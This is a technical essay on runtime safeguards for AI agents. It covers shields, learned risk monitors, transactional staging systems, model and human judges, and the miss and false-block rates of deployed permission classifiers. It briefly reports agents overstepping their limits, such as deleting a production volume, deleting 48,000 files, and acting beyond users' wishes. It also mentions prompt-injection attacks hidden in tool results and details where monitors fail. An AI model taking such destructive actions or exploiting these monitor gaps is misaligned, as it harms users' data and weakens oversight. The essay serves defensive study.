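Analyzing every state in advance becomes impractical as the environment grows. Könighofer and colleagues therefore compute the shield while the agent works. For example, a robot entering a corridor doesn't have to choose a direction until it reaches the end, so a program can use that time to calculate the risk of each turn.

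They tested this on a two-player version of the computer game Snake. Looking 17 steps ahead took less than a second in the worst case, but the time grew exponentially with the number of steps, and looking nearly 30 steps ahead took more than 10 seconds on average. An earlier shield for a similar game, computed entirely in advance, had needed about 6 hours to cover 10 steps. Shielded and unshielded agents each played 100 games. The shielded agent won 96 and the unshielded agent won 54.

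A shield that looks a fixed number of steps ahead can't detect dead ends beyond that point. On Wednesday, a shield that looks only one day ahead will let the agent delete the account, because the violation doesn't happen until Friday. The horizon should therefore reach the shop's longest deadline. But Könighofer and colleagues warn that errors in the model can add up as the horizon grows. They also can't guarantee how long a computation will take, so the agent must be able to wait for the result. An agent that issues refunds can usually wait, but not when the deadline is minutes away.

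The Snake experiments also showed that an agent can come to depend on its shield. Könighofer and colleagues trained agents to take risks in order to cut off the other snake. When tested with a shield, an agent trained without one won 913 of 1,000 games, and an agent trained with one won 906. When tested without a shield, they won 870 and 698. Penalizing the agent during training for every blocked action didn't close this gap. A company that trains an agent with a shield should therefore keep the shield in place afterwards.

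The model behind a shield may also become outdated. *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2020) describes earlier work in which a program re-estimates the environment's probabilities during operation and periodically builds a new shield. The shop could do this if its payment company became less reliable. If the success rate fell from 0.9 to 0.7, the risk of trying the refund on Thursday would rise from 0.01 to 0.09. Even the safest action that day would then exceed the threshold of 0.05, so the agent would have to start on Wednesday.

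Rules can change too, and combining a shield for each rule can still leave the agent with no allowed action. Suppose one rule requires the refund by Friday, and another forbids refunds while a fraud check is open. The agent can satisfy either rule on its own. But if the check is still open on Friday, the first rule's shield allows only the refund, and the second rule's shield blocks it. The program has to treat this state as a new dead end and work backwards from it, which may show that someone has to start the fraud check by Wednesday.

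Corsi and colleagues use this procedure to adapt a robot's shield as it discovers obstacles. They compute one shield for each possible obstacle position in advance, intersect the shields for the obstacles the robot has found, and then remove the new dead ends. With 400 possible positions, preparing a shield for every combination would have required solving 2⁴⁰⁰ problems. Their method took about 3 to 19 minutes to prepare, depending on how finely they divided the space, and then from a fraction of a second to a few seconds per step. This was up to five times faster than computing each new shield from scratch.

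### When the shield has incomplete or late information

Corsi and colleagues' robot can only detect nearby obstacles. The shield treats everything outside the robot's field of view as unsafe, so it allows a movement only if the robot can then stay within the visible area forever. As the robot moves, the program tries to build a shield for the new view. If the robot would already be in a dead end under the new shield, the program keeps the old one, which is still valid because the obstacles don't move. The robot never collided with anything, but it sometimes got stuck.

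A gate for tool calls could follow the same principle by assuming that an action might destroy any record the gate can't inspect. This would have blocked the PocketOS deletion, because nothing in the request showed that the volume was safe to delete. It would also block many harmless deletions, so the agent would need a way to look up the missing facts. Unlike the robot's obstacles, a database can also change while the old shield is still in use.

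Delayed information alone can create a dead end. Suppose the agent attempts the refund on Friday afternoon and the payment company doesn't confirm the result until Monday. Until then, the shield has to allow for both outcomes. If the customer has the money, a second refund could exceed the sum paid and violate R1, but if the payment failed, doing nothing will violate the deadline. No action is safe in both cases, even though each case has a safe action.

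A shield that accounts for the delay would have required the agent to attempt the refund earlier, while there was still time to learn the result and try again. The model can also include actions that only gather information, such as asking the payment company for a transfer's status. With a three-day delay, the agent in the Thursday example can't use the second attempt unless it has a faster way to find out whether the first one worked.

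### Agents whose states nobody can list

The water tank has a few hundred relevant states. A coding agent with access to a company's servers can reach more states than anyone could list, and nobody knows in advance which commands it will write. A shield's abstraction, however, has to cover only what matters to the rule. For the refund deadline, that is whether the account exists, whether the refund has gone out, and how much time remains.

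The difficulty is knowing how every available action affects those facts. This is feasible for the shop's agent, which has four tools. But an agent that can run arbitrary code might delete the account in ways that the model doesn't include. The shield could block every unfamiliar command, but then the agent would be of little use.

A program can also learn the model from recorded runs. *ProbGuard* (Wang and Wei, 2025), from the group that developed AgentSpec, presents such a system. An expert first chooses a few yes-or-no facts that matter to the rule. For a household robot that mustn't leave the stove unattended for too long, the facts are whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away for longer than the limit. Each combination of answers is an abstract state, so n facts give at most 2ⁿ states.

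ProbGuard then counts how often the recorded runs pass from one state to another. If the runs left state i a total of n(i) times, n(i, j) of them to state j, and the expert considers k(i) transitions from state i possible, the estimated probability of going from i to j is

(n(i, j) + 1) / (n(i) + k(i)).

Adding 1 to each count gives every possible transition some probability, even if it never appears in the records. When the records contain few visits to a state, the formula gives its possible transitions nearly equal probabilities, so these estimates are little more than guesses. The probabilities define a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current one. ProbGuard uses this model to calculate the probability that the run will stay safe. If that probability falls below a threshold θ, ProbGuard either stops the agent or adds a warning to the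 agent's prompt.

Wang and Wei tested ProbGuard on simulated household tasks with an agent based on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. They learned each Markov chain from 30 runs:

| Response to a predicted violation | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No monitoring | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stop the agent, θ = 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Stop the agent, θ = 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop the agent, θ = 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
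| Stop the agent, θ = 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Warn the agent, θ = 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

Stopping the agent at the strictest threshold prevented nearly all unsafe runs but also cut completed tasks by more than four-fifths. Warnings were a much better compromise, reducing unsafe runs by 65% while keeping about 80% of completed tasks. But the agent doesn't have to follow a warning, and one run in seven was still unsafe. In their survey, Dantas and colleagues cite the 65% reduction as evidence for runtime monitoring, but note that such monitors' guarantees cover only single steps or short horizons.

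Tests with a driving simulator, whose software doesn't use a language model, give a better idea of the prediction error. ProbGuard predicted all the violations in seven scenarios. On runs that stayed safe, it raised no false alarms at θ = 0.3, but the false-alarm rate was 75% at θ = 0.5 and 100% at θ = 0.7. The longest warning came 38.66 seconds before a collision, but at θ = 0.7, the setting that raised an alarm on every safe run. At θ = 0.3, warnings came between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds ahead. A 0.01-second warning is useless because a single check takes about 0.1 seconds.

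A shield estimates the risk of a proposed action, assuming the agent will act as safely as it can afterwards, whereas ProbGuard estimates the risk of the current state, assuming the agent will carry on as it did in the recorded runs. ProbGuard's model contains no separate actions, so it can't compare a refund with a deletion before either happens. If the agent deletes the account on Wednesday, ProbGuard may correctly report that a violation is now almost certain, but the account will already be gone. It is better suited to dangers that build up gradually, such as a pot left on the stove, than to a single irreversible call.

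### What the learned model's guarantee assumes

Wang and Wei prove that with enough recorded runs, the estimated probability of staying safe differs from the true one by at most ε, with confidence of at least 1 − δ. For an error of 0.1 and 95% confidence, the household tasks would need between 530 and about 100,000 runs. The driving scenarios would need 185 to 1,016, but only with a simpler estimate that assumes transitions missing from the records never happen. Wang and Wei used 30 runs in both cases and acknowledged that this was too few for the guarantee to apply.

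Thirty runs are especially inadequate for rare accidents. If an agent makes a certain disastrous call in 1% of runs, there is a 74% chance that 30 runs won't include it.

More runs wouldn't remove the other assumptions. The theorem requires that the future depend only on the current abstract state. Suppose the shop's expert recorded whether a refund was outstanding but not how much time was left. The model would then treat Thursday, when trying the refund leaves a risk of 0.01, the same as Friday, when it leaves 0.1. If both days were equally common in the records, it would estimate a risk of 0.055 for each, which is wrong for both. The records must also come from an agent that behaves like the current one, so changing the agent's model or prompt, or even ProbGuard's own warnings, can make them outdated.

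Finally, an error of 0.1 is too large for many decisions about irreversible actions. In the refund example, the shield has to distinguish a risk of 0.01 from one of 0.1, and a model with that error might not be accurate enough to do so. Reducing the error to 0.01 would take roughly 100 times as many runs. When a rule involves only a few tools, it is more efficient to write the model's structure by hand and estimate only the missing numbers from data. A programmer can specify that refunds need an account without observing a failed refund, and a thousand recorded payments are enough to estimate the payment company's failure rate to within about two percentage points.

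## Holding effects back until the check has passed

A shield has to predict what an action will do. Staging can avoid this by carrying out the action provisionally, so a program can test the postcondition on the actual result before the system makes the change permanent or discards it.

### Testing a real result inside a database

Databases have long supported staging through transactions. A transaction groups changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. Until a program commits the transaction, other users don't see the changes and the database can still undo them, which is called rolling back.

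This makes R5, the rule that deleting one account changes no other record, much easier to check. The shop can delete the account inside a transaction, list the records that disappeared, and roll back if any of them is an invoice. The list includes linked records that whoever wrote the check never thought of. Without staging, the gate has to work out from the database's linking rules which records would disappear.

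Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Approved Actions*, built a system of this kind called EffectMatch. In their main example, an application approves changing invoice 4711 from "pending" to "paid". The agent's command does this and reports success, but it also sets off a trigger, a stored rule that makes the database respond to one change with another. The trigger inserts a notification that nobody approved. EffectMatch runs the command inside an open transaction, records every write, and compares the writes with the approved changes. Because they differ, it rolls back both the invoice update and the notification. The comparison tests the frame condition automatically, since any unapproved change counts as a violation.

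For 12 tasks in shopping, customer support and travel, Zhang and colleagues worked out the correct result before each run and then introduced faults, such as a missing change or a refund that was one unit too high. EffectMatch rejected all 117 runs with a wrong result and committed all 36 fault-free runs. A simpler system that discarded a run only when a tool reported an error committed all 117 wrong results. Having an exact description of the correct result almost guarantees EffectMatch's perfect score, but in a real shop it would be hard to produce that description for every request.

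Another of their tests shows how much a reviewer can miss by judging an action before it runs. It used 38 pairs of cases in which the information available beforehand was identical, but one action in each pair had a hidden effect. GPT-5.6 Sol approved both actions in 8 pairs and neither in the other 30, so it let 8 hidden effects through and held up 30 harmless actions. A better reviewer with the same information would face the same trade-off, because approving the harmless action in a pair also means approving the one with the hidden effect. Comparing the actual results distinguished the cases in all 38 pairs. In local simulations, this kind of check typically added about a millisecond per task.

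### Compensating for what a database can't roll back

A database can roll back only its own changes. Once the payment company has sent a refund, rolling back the shop's records doesn't recover the money. Long transactions may also make other users of the database wait until an agent or a customer responds.

In 1987 Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed sagas for long jobs. A saga commits each step immediately and pairs it with a compensating step, such as a cancellation for a booking. If a later step fails, the system runs the compensating steps in reverse order. SagaLLM, a system from 2025, applies this to agents. According to *POLAR* (2026), SagaLLM generates the compensating actions when it constructs the workflow. Sagas suit refundable bookings, but they can't undo the sending of an email.

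### Atomix: different treatment for different effects

Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, combine compensation with staging. In their example, an agent reserves a flight, a hotel and a rental car, then sends a confirmation email. Each tool has an adapter, a short piece of code that declares which resources the tool touches, what class of effect it has, and how to undo the effect if that is possible. The class determines when the tool runs:

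| Class of effect | Example | When the tool runs | If Atomix aborts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible, sometimes at a cost | Hotel booking | Immediately | Atomix cancels the booking |
| Bufferable | Writing a local file | On commit | Atomix discards the prepared write |
| Irreversible | Email or money transfer | On commit | Atomix discards the call |

If the flight booking fails, Atomix cancels the other reservations and discards the unsent confirmation email. The traveller may still owe a cancellation fee.

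Atomix collects the agent's calls in a transaction. When the calls for this part of the task are finished, the orchestrator (the program that runs the agent) seals the transaction, which then accepts no more actions. Without the seal, the agent could add another email after the check had passed. If a late action does arrive, Atomix aborts the entire transaction.

A sealed transaction may still have to wait for earlier work on the same resources. Let R(T) be the set of resources that transaction T has read or may change, and let e(T) be its position in the order of work. Each resource r also has a number, frontier(r). The orchestrator may raise this number to e only when every transaction with a position below e that touches r has either committed or aborted. T can commit only if

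frontier(r) ≥ e(T) for every r in R(T).

Suppose a customer paid 80 euros for an order and has already been refunded 50. Two agents working on the order read these figures, and each proposes to refund the remaining 30. Either refund alone would satisfy R1, but together they would bring total refunds to 110 euros. If the transactions have positions 7 and 8, the second must wait until the first has finished. By then the shop has refunded 80 euros, so the second agent's figure is out of date. Atomix aborts the second transaction and schedules a retry with the new figure, and the precondition for R1 then blocks the refund.

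Atomix also aborts if a tool fails, if the orchestrator chooses a different plan, or if a final check rejects the transaction. It then discards everything it was holding and compensates for the reversible effects, starting with those that depend on the others.

A postcondition belongs in the final check. Atomix has a hook where the shop can attach its own program to inspect the sealed transaction before release. Without such a program, Atomix controls when effects go out but doesn't check whether they are right. When Mohammadi and colleagues submitted 22 invalid transactions, Atomix committed all 22 with the hook empty and none with a suitable check attached. For R4, the attached program could read the complete email, but an ordinary program would still have trouble judging whether the email reveals another customer's data.

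### What Atomix prevented

Mohammadi and colleagues tested recovery from faults on tau-bench's shop tasks, with GPT-4.1 as the agent. In the hardest setting, each tool call had a 30% chance of a fault, such as a timeout or a reply lost after the tool had acted. A run counted as a clean success only if the agent completed the task and left no duplicates or unfinished cancellations. Atomix achieved this in 17 of 30 runs (57%).

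Checkpoint replay, which restores the agent's saved state after a fault and reruns the steps, achieved it in 16 runs (53%), a statistical tie. Six other methods achieved it in 0% to 7% of runs. The top two methods also tied in a larger comparison of 114 runs each at a fault rate of 0.10. Real tools fail much less often than those in the hardest setting, so the ranking is more informative than the percentages.

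Replaying steps is much riskier when one of them sends an email. In a separate test, Mohammadi and colleagues ran a workflow that had to be abandoned for one of five reasons, with 100 trials for each. No email should have gone out in any of these 500 trials:

| Method | Invalid emails sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| Atomix | 0 |
| Two other methods programmed to hold this email | 0 |
| Checkpoint replay | 200 |
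| Saga with compensating steps | 400 |
| No transactions | 500 |
| Atomix with the email in the wrong class | 300 |

In another 500 trials where the email was valid, every method sent it every time. The two other methods with a perfect score needed about 30 and 50 lines of code per tool, compared with 17 for Atomix, so Atomix is more convenient than they are but no safer.

Atomix's result of zero depends on someone classifying the email correctly in advance. If the class is wrong, Atomix sends the email immediately, before the final check can stop it. This mistake is easy to make when whether an action can be undone depends on the interface used. A programmer who knew that customers could undo a deletion on Railway's website might have classed "delete volume" as reversible. Atomix would then have sent the deletion through the API immediately.

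### Cordon: checking the task as a whole

Some violations appear only when several steps are combined. *Cordon* (Chen, Liu et al., 2026) describes an agent that investigates an outage. It reads a log that contains a secret access key, writes a summary, and prepares a message to colleagues. Each step is reasonable by itself, but the message may disclose the key. Cordon therefore records which earlier results each result was derived from, and checks this record before releasing the message.

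Its condition for committing a transaction T is

commit(T) ⇒ valid(T, Cₜ) ∧ staged(E) ∧ recoverable(W, D),

where ⇒ means "only if" and ∧ means "and". Cₜ stands for the user's intent, the agent's permissions and the policy at time t. E contains the effects on the outside world, which must still be on hold, while W and D contain the local writes and deletions, which Cordon must still be able to undo. Cordon makes local changes in a separate copy of the files and holds outgoing messages in an outbox.

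Running a command on a copy can reveal effects that are not obvious from its text. In one test, a helper command that looked routine also changed a file that controls remote logins. Cordon found the change in the copy and blocked it. In another test, a cleanup command stayed within its permitted folder but deleted more files than the policy allowed. A similar limit on deletions could have stopped the Claude Code agent that deleted 48,000 files, if its commands had run on a copy.

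Chen and colleagues tested 45 workflows that each contained a risky effect. An unprotected agent committed the effect in all 45, while Cordon stopped it every time before it happened. Adapters that imitated existing defenses stopped 14 and detected another 5 only after the damage. On subsets of two benchmarks of ordinary tasks, Cordon completed about as many tasks as the unprotected agent (90.0% compared with 87.5% on tau-bench, and 100% for both on Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work). This shows that Cordon doesn't simply block everything, which would also have stopped all 45 risky effects. But Chen and colleagues built the risky workflows around the kinds of violation that Cordon checks for, so it probably misses a larger share of violations in other tasks.

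Cordon also rolled back changes more thoroughly than the usual tools do. After a failed step, it restored the files well enough for work to continue in all 15 trials. Git's ordinary restore command succeeded in none, because it left behind files that git wasn't tracking. The main drawback was the time spent waiting for approvals. When a user approved every risky action, the average task took 31 seconds instead of 26.

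### MemTX: holding actions until beliefs are settled

A staged refund can pass every check and still be wrong if the agent's information is false. *MemTX* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for agents that share a memory. Suppose one agent notes that order 841 is eligible for a refund, and a second agent reads the note and issues the refund. If the note came from a faulty tool result, correcting the note later won't reverse the refund.

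MemTX treats a new note as tentative and blocks irreversible calls while the note has that status. Before committing the note, a program checks whether the evidence is strong enough, whether the note is still valid, whether it conflicts with other notes, and whether it depends on a withdrawn note. If somebody later withdraws a committed note, MemTX also withdraws or quarantines everything derived from it. It records any refund based on the withdrawn information as damage it can't undo.

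In 24 simulated refund cases, none of five models took an irreversible action on a wrong value when using MemTX. With the eight other methods, they did so in 12.5% to 50% of cases. One of these methods, a reimplementation of Cordon, did poorly partly because Cordon wasn't designed to manage shared beliefs. On a broader set of 90 tasks, MemTX completed the most with four of the models. With GPT-5.5, the strongest model, it completed 75.6%, statistically tied with a version of Cordon that could also withdraw derived notes, which completed 77.8%.

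The gate is weaker than these results might suggest because it checks only whether any notes are unsettled, not whether the notes behind the refund are true. Once a false note passes the checks, it no longer blocks the refund. A stricter version also requires at least one note that has passed the full process, but that note can be unrelated to the refund, and the main tests with models didn't use this version. MemTX also gives each tool a fixed label, reversible or irreversible, but neither label is right for a refund that the shop can cancel only until the bank settles it.

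### Changes between the check and the release

A correct check can be out of date by the time the effect goes out. For example, the shop's program might approve an email containing a delivery address, and the customer might then change the address before the email is sent. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, built a benchmark of 66 agent tasks to study it. Combining three defenses reduced the share of runs with such a vulnerability from 12% to 8%. For agents that use websites, *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) proposes comparing the page with its earlier state immediately before every click, and pausing if something relevant has changed. This leaves less time for an unnoticed change, but the page can still change between the comparison and the click.

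Inside a single database, a program can prevent other changes to the data it covers between the check and the commit. EffectMatch does this by locking the relevant tables before it reads the initial state and keeping them locked until it commits or rolls back. It also ties its approval to the specific result it checked. Zhang and colleagues tested this second protection by having EffectMatch approve a file that marked an invoice as paid, then substituting a file that marked it as cancelled. EffectMatch rejected all 20 substitutions, but committed all 20 when the researchers removed that protection.

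Locks make other users wait. When four agents worked on conflicting changes to the same order, locking the entire workflow prevented every violation, but with an average wait of 112 milliseconds. Atomix also prevented every violation, with no waiting, while agents without transactions caused about five violations per run. Atomix protects only against changes made through its own adapters. If an employee changes the order in another program, Atomix may not detect that its data is out of date.

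Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Evidence to Effect*, give separate guarantees for local and external effects. For a local effect, one transaction checks the agent's current permission and records the effect. For an external effect, which happens at another company, the receiver has to check the permission again when it acts, but an ordinary mail server won't check whether the shop still wants to send a message. In 24 live runs, they changed a permission while an agent's call was in progress. All 12 changes that affected the action stopped it, and none of the 12 unrelated changes did. Two alternative designs that made the same checks did equally well, so the result depends on checking at the moment of commitment rather than on a particular design.

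### What staging can't hold back

Many outside services can't prepare an action and wait for approval. Zhang and colleagues used EffectMatch with GitHub, a website for storing and managing code, where it could read the result only after making a change. It detected all 40 cases of a wrong title and stopped the work that depended on them, but the wrong titles stayed in place. PocketOS had a similar problem, because only Railway could have staged the deletion of its volume.

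Railway's new 48-hour delay is a form of staging by the receiver. If a volume goes offline immediately but its data survives for two days, a monitor that tests whether production still works can detect the problem in time to recover the data. If the volume stays online until the delay ends, the monitor won't detect the problem until the data is gone.

Reversible effects cause a different problem, because Atomix carries them out before the final check. A hotel that receives a reservation, for example, may turn away another guest, and cancelling an hour later doesn't bring that guest back. Cancellations can also fail. When Mohammadi and colleagues made compensating steps fail with a probability of 0.3, 43 of 600 transactions left effects that hadn't been undone. Atomix correctly flagged all 43, so a person could deal with them.

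Releasing several irreversible effects can also fail partway. Under R3, the shop might hold a refund and its notice, check them together, and release both. In theory, an edit automaton releases them in a single step, but Atomix has to send one after the other. If the refund goes through but the mail server keeps rejecting the notice, Atomix stops after a limited number of retries and records what went out. Mohammadi and colleagues point out that no software on the shop's side can prevent such a partial release. Both receivers would have to support a shared commit procedure, which ordinary mail servers don't.

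Finally, an agent sometimes needs the result of an action that the system is holding back. While Atomix holds a refund, the agent receives only a message that the call is queued. If the agent then tells the customer that the money is on its way, and the final check rejects the refund, the shop has made a false promise. Cordon treats the agent's final answer to the user as an external effect, so the commit check covers it too.

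The agent also can't include the payment's reference number in the notice, because the number doesn't exist yet. The shop could commit the refund first and write the notice afterwards, but then the refund would be final before anyone could check the notice. It would probably be better to leave a blank for the number and have a program fill it in once the payment has gone through. The notice would then differ from the checked version only in that field, and a program can easily verify that it contains a reference number and nothing else.

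## Rules that only a fallible judge can evaluate

R4, the rule against revealing another customer's personal data, has no exact test, even when the system holds the complete email before sending it. Checking it requires a judge, a model or person that estimates whether a rule is met and is sometimes wrong. A model judge typically scores each draft, for example from 0 to 100, and the gate blocks drafts that score at or above a threshold.

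### Two error rates and the curve between them

The miss rate is the share of violating emails that the gate lets through. The false-block rate is the share of compliant emails that the gate blocks. Neither rate depends on how common violations are, but the number of errors does. Suppose the miss rate is 5%, the false-block rate is 10%, and one draft in 1,000 violates R4. Out of 100,000 drafts, the gate would stop 95 of the 100 violations along with 9,990 harmless emails. Fewer than 1% of the blocked emails would be violations, so anyone reviewing them would soon expect each one to be a false alarm.

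Lowering the threshold reduces misses and increases false blocks. Plotting the two rates for every threshold gives the ROC curve, which runs from allowing everything, with a miss rate of 100%, to blocking everything, with a false-block rate of 100%.

To see what limits this curve, suppose the shop can tell only three kinds of draft apart:

| What the draft contains | Share of violating drafts | Share of compliant drafts | Ratio |
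|---|---|---|---|
| Another customer's name | 70% | 1% | 70 |
| A reference to another person, without a name | 25% | 9% | 2.8 |
| No mention of anyone else | 5% | 90% | 0.06 |

If the gate blocks only the first kind of draft, it misses 30% of violations and blocks 1% of compliant drafts. If it blocks the first two kinds, it misses 5% of violations and blocks 10% of compliant drafts. It can also achieve rates in between by blocking a random share of the second kind. For example, if it blocks every draft of the first kind and a random half of the second, the rates are 17.5% and 5.5%.

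In 1933 Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved that no rule can do better than blocking in order of this ratio. Suppose a rule lets through some drafts that name another customer but blocks some that mention nobody else. Blocking more of the first kind and fewer of the second could catch the same number of violations with fewer false blocks. Ray applies the result to gates for agents. No prompt, combination of models or extra layer of software can beat the best trade-off curve between violations caught and false blocks for the information it uses. A particular judge may do worse than this limit because its score discards some of what the text contains.

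### Moving the curve with new information

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, tested how much an approver's information matters with 102 pairs of coding tasks. Both tasks in a pair have the same request and command, but in one, the tool that the command runs also deletes or overwrites a protected file. As in the EffectMatch tests, an approver that doesn't observe the effects can't distinguish the two. TS-Guard, a model trained to assess tool calls, blocked 8.8% of the tasks that damaged a protected file and 8.8% of those that didn't.

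Wu and colleagues' system, Caper, runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace, gives a model a short report of the effects, and then keeps or discards the result. It blocked the dangerous command in 84.3% of the dangerous tasks and the harmless command in only 1.0% of the matching harmless tasks. When the same model had to predict the effects without the report, it prevented at least as much harm but blocked 61.8% of the harmless commands.

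A trial run doesn't help with R4, because the harm happens when the recipient reads the email. The judge needs other customers' records instead. The sentence about the person at the same address who returned the same ring looks harmless unless the judge knows that another customer lives there. The gate could give the judge every record the agent opened during the session.

More information helps only if the judge can use it. Ray built 123 pairs of tool calls that were identical except for whether the instruction came from the user or from a tool's output. A model with 7 billion parameters rated the unauthorized call as riskier in 116 pairs, but a model with half a billion parameters gave both calls the same score in every pair.

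### How misses accumulate over a run

Misses accumulate in the same way as the risks that a step-by-step shield allows. If a judge has a miss rate β and all H steps of a run are violations, the probability that the gate misses at least one is

1 − (1 − β)ᴴ.

With a miss rate of 0.02 and 50 steps, this is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 0.64. If each step has only a probability q of being a violation, the formula becomes

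1 − (1 − qβ)ᴴ.

If one step in 20 is a violation on average, the probability falls to 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 0.049. The risk over a run therefore depends as much on how often the agent attempts violations as on how often the judge misses them. If every step were a violation, the miss rate would have to be about 0.1% to keep the risk below 5%.

Both formulas assume that the judge's errors are independent across steps. The second also assumes that violations occur independently and at a constant rate, which may be false if blocking one action changes what the agent tries next. If the agent puts the same revealing sentence in all 50 emails, the judge will probably catch all of them or miss all of them, so the probability of at least one miss stays close to 0.02. Even without independence, the risk can't exceed the expected number of misses. This limits the risk to 0.05 in the second example but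 is uninformative in the first, where the expected number is 1.

### Setting the threshold by conformal calibration

A score of 70 from a model doesn't mean that the email has a 70% probability of violating R4. Conformal calibration avoids interpreting the scores by using only their order. To keep the miss rate at or below a target δ, the shop would do the following:

1. Collect n emails that are known to violate R4.
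2. Have the judge score each one, and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. Calculate (n + 1) × δ and round down to a whole number k.
4. Use the k-th lowest score as the threshold, and block every draft that scores at least that much. If k is 0, block everything.

With 99 violating emails and a target of 5%, k is 5, so the threshold is the fifth-lowest score. The next violating email is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions in the combined ranking. The gate can miss it only if it lands among the lowest five, which happens with a probability of at most 5%.

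This works with any judge, even a poor one, and with a finite number of examples. It requires future violations to be exchangeable with the collected ones, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets and future emails, so an unlucky set can produce a threshold with a higher miss rate, and the judge may still miss most violations of one rare kind. The guarantee no longer holds if someone can influence what the judge reads, because new violations may then score lower than the old ones.

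Conformal calibration doesn't limit false blocks, and a strict target needs many examples. With fewer than 19 violations, a 5% target always gives k = 0. To cover a run of 50 steps without assuming independence, Ray divides the target by the number of steps, which makes it 0.1% per step. The shop would then have to block every email until it had at least 999 known violations. It could instead calibrate on whole sessions, which avoids the division but requires past sessions to be exchangeable with future ones.

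### What calibration cost 23 judges

Ray tried this on 132 short instructions from AgentDojo, a benchmark with attackers' instructions hidden in tool results. The 97 users' tasks counted as compliant, and the 35 attackers' goals counted as violations. The 23 judges read only the instruction, not the tool call or anything that happened before it.

With a 5% target, every calibrated judge blocked everything. Ray used half of the violations for calibration and the other half for testing, and 17 or 18 calibration examples are too few for that target, however good the judge is. With a 10% target, the threshold was the lowest score that any violation in the calibration half received. Gemma-2-9B, a small open-weight model, then missed about 1% of violations but blocked 78% of compliant instructions (plus or minus about 12 percentage points).

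A single violation that looks harmless can lower the threshold this far, and some of the attackers' goals do look harmless as text. Whether an instruction to send money is a violation depends on who gave it, which these judges couldn't see. On a separate set of 60 tool calls, a model with 7 billion parameters did much better with the same 10% target, missing 6.4% of violations and blocking only 3% of compliant calls. The 78% therefore shows the risk of giving a judge sparse information and few examples, but it is little evidence of how a judge would do with complete emails and customer records.

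Ray also measured the probability that each judge would score a random violation above a random compliant instruction. It ranged from 0.66 to 0.86, where guessing would give 0.5, and larger models weren't consistently better. Judges with similar results on this measure can still have very different false-block rates at the low miss rates that matter for irreversible actions. A company choosing a judge should ask for the false-block rate at the miss rate it can tolerate.

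### People as judges

A person who approves an agent's actions also has a miss rate and a false-block rate. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the figure at 97%. Most prompts are probably for harmless commands, which a careful reviewer would also approve, so these figures don't prove carelessness. They do imply that people have a low false-block rate in ordinary use, around 3% or less if nearly all the commands are harmless.

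To measure how often people miss dangerous commands, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue can explain that decline, but not why most testers missed the command even early on.

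The testers weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose than a developer with a real database. Anthropic also sells the automated alternative it compared them with. Even so, a miss rate of 86% would need a very large correction to become acceptable for irreversible actions.

People seem to pay more attention to some questions than to others. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of permission prompts. This may be because a plan explains what the agent is trying to do, which a single command may not, or because users disagree with plans more often. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. The experiment doesn't contradict this advice, because it tested people responding to a stream of routine prompts, rather than examining one important change.

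### Classifiers in deployed coding agents

Anthropic's alternative, auto mode, uses a model to decide whether an action may run. In August 2026 it replaced manual approval as the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans. In the version Anthropic first described, a fast filter gives a yes-or-no answer and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the model examines the same information again with step-by-step reasoning. This second stage greatly reduces false blocks but lets through more of the dangerous actions.

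*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Most of the agent's actions run inside a sandbox, and a separate agent reviews requests to act outside it. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an independent test of Claude Code's classifier in April 2026, which used deliberately ambiguous requests, such as cancelling "my stale job" when similar jobs belonged to other people.

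| Judge | Test | Miss rate | False-block rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid testers | One dangerous command per session | 86.4% | Not reported |
| Claude Code auto mode, August 2026 | The same commands | 11.0% | Not reported |
| Auto mode, fast filter only | Anthropic's internal use | 6.6% | 8.5% |
| Auto mode, both stages | Anthropic's internal use | 17% | 0.4% |
| Auto mode, both stages | Ji and colleagues' ambiguous requests | 70.3% | 31.9% |
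| Codex Auto-review | Synthetic dangerous actions and OpenAI's internal use | 9.7% | 0.9% |

The two rows for Anthropic's internal use show the trade-off within one system. If errors are independent, a false-block rate of 8.5% would interrupt 99% of runs with 50 harmless calls, while a rate of 0.4% would interrupt 18%. Anthropic accepted more misses to get the lower rate. The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

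In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a request to clean up a proposed code change doesn't authorize overwriting the project's history. The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' results. When Anthropic added those, the classifier did worse on these cases, even though more information can't make an ideal judge less accurate.

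Ji and colleagues' figures cover only the 160 actions that the classifier evaluated. They point out that their miss rate isn't comparable with Anthropic's, because they chose requests for which permitted and forbidden targets were easy to confuse. Both rates can be right, because a miss rate depends on the kind of case as well as the judge. The shop therefore can't take a miss rate measured on a coding agent and apply it to emails about refunds.

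The 0.9% for Codex is the share of actions that Auto-review rejected although users had approved them. It equals the false-block rate only if those users were right to approve the actions, and the experiment with the paid testers makes that doubtful. Trębacz and colleagues don't expect such systems to provide deterministic guarantees.

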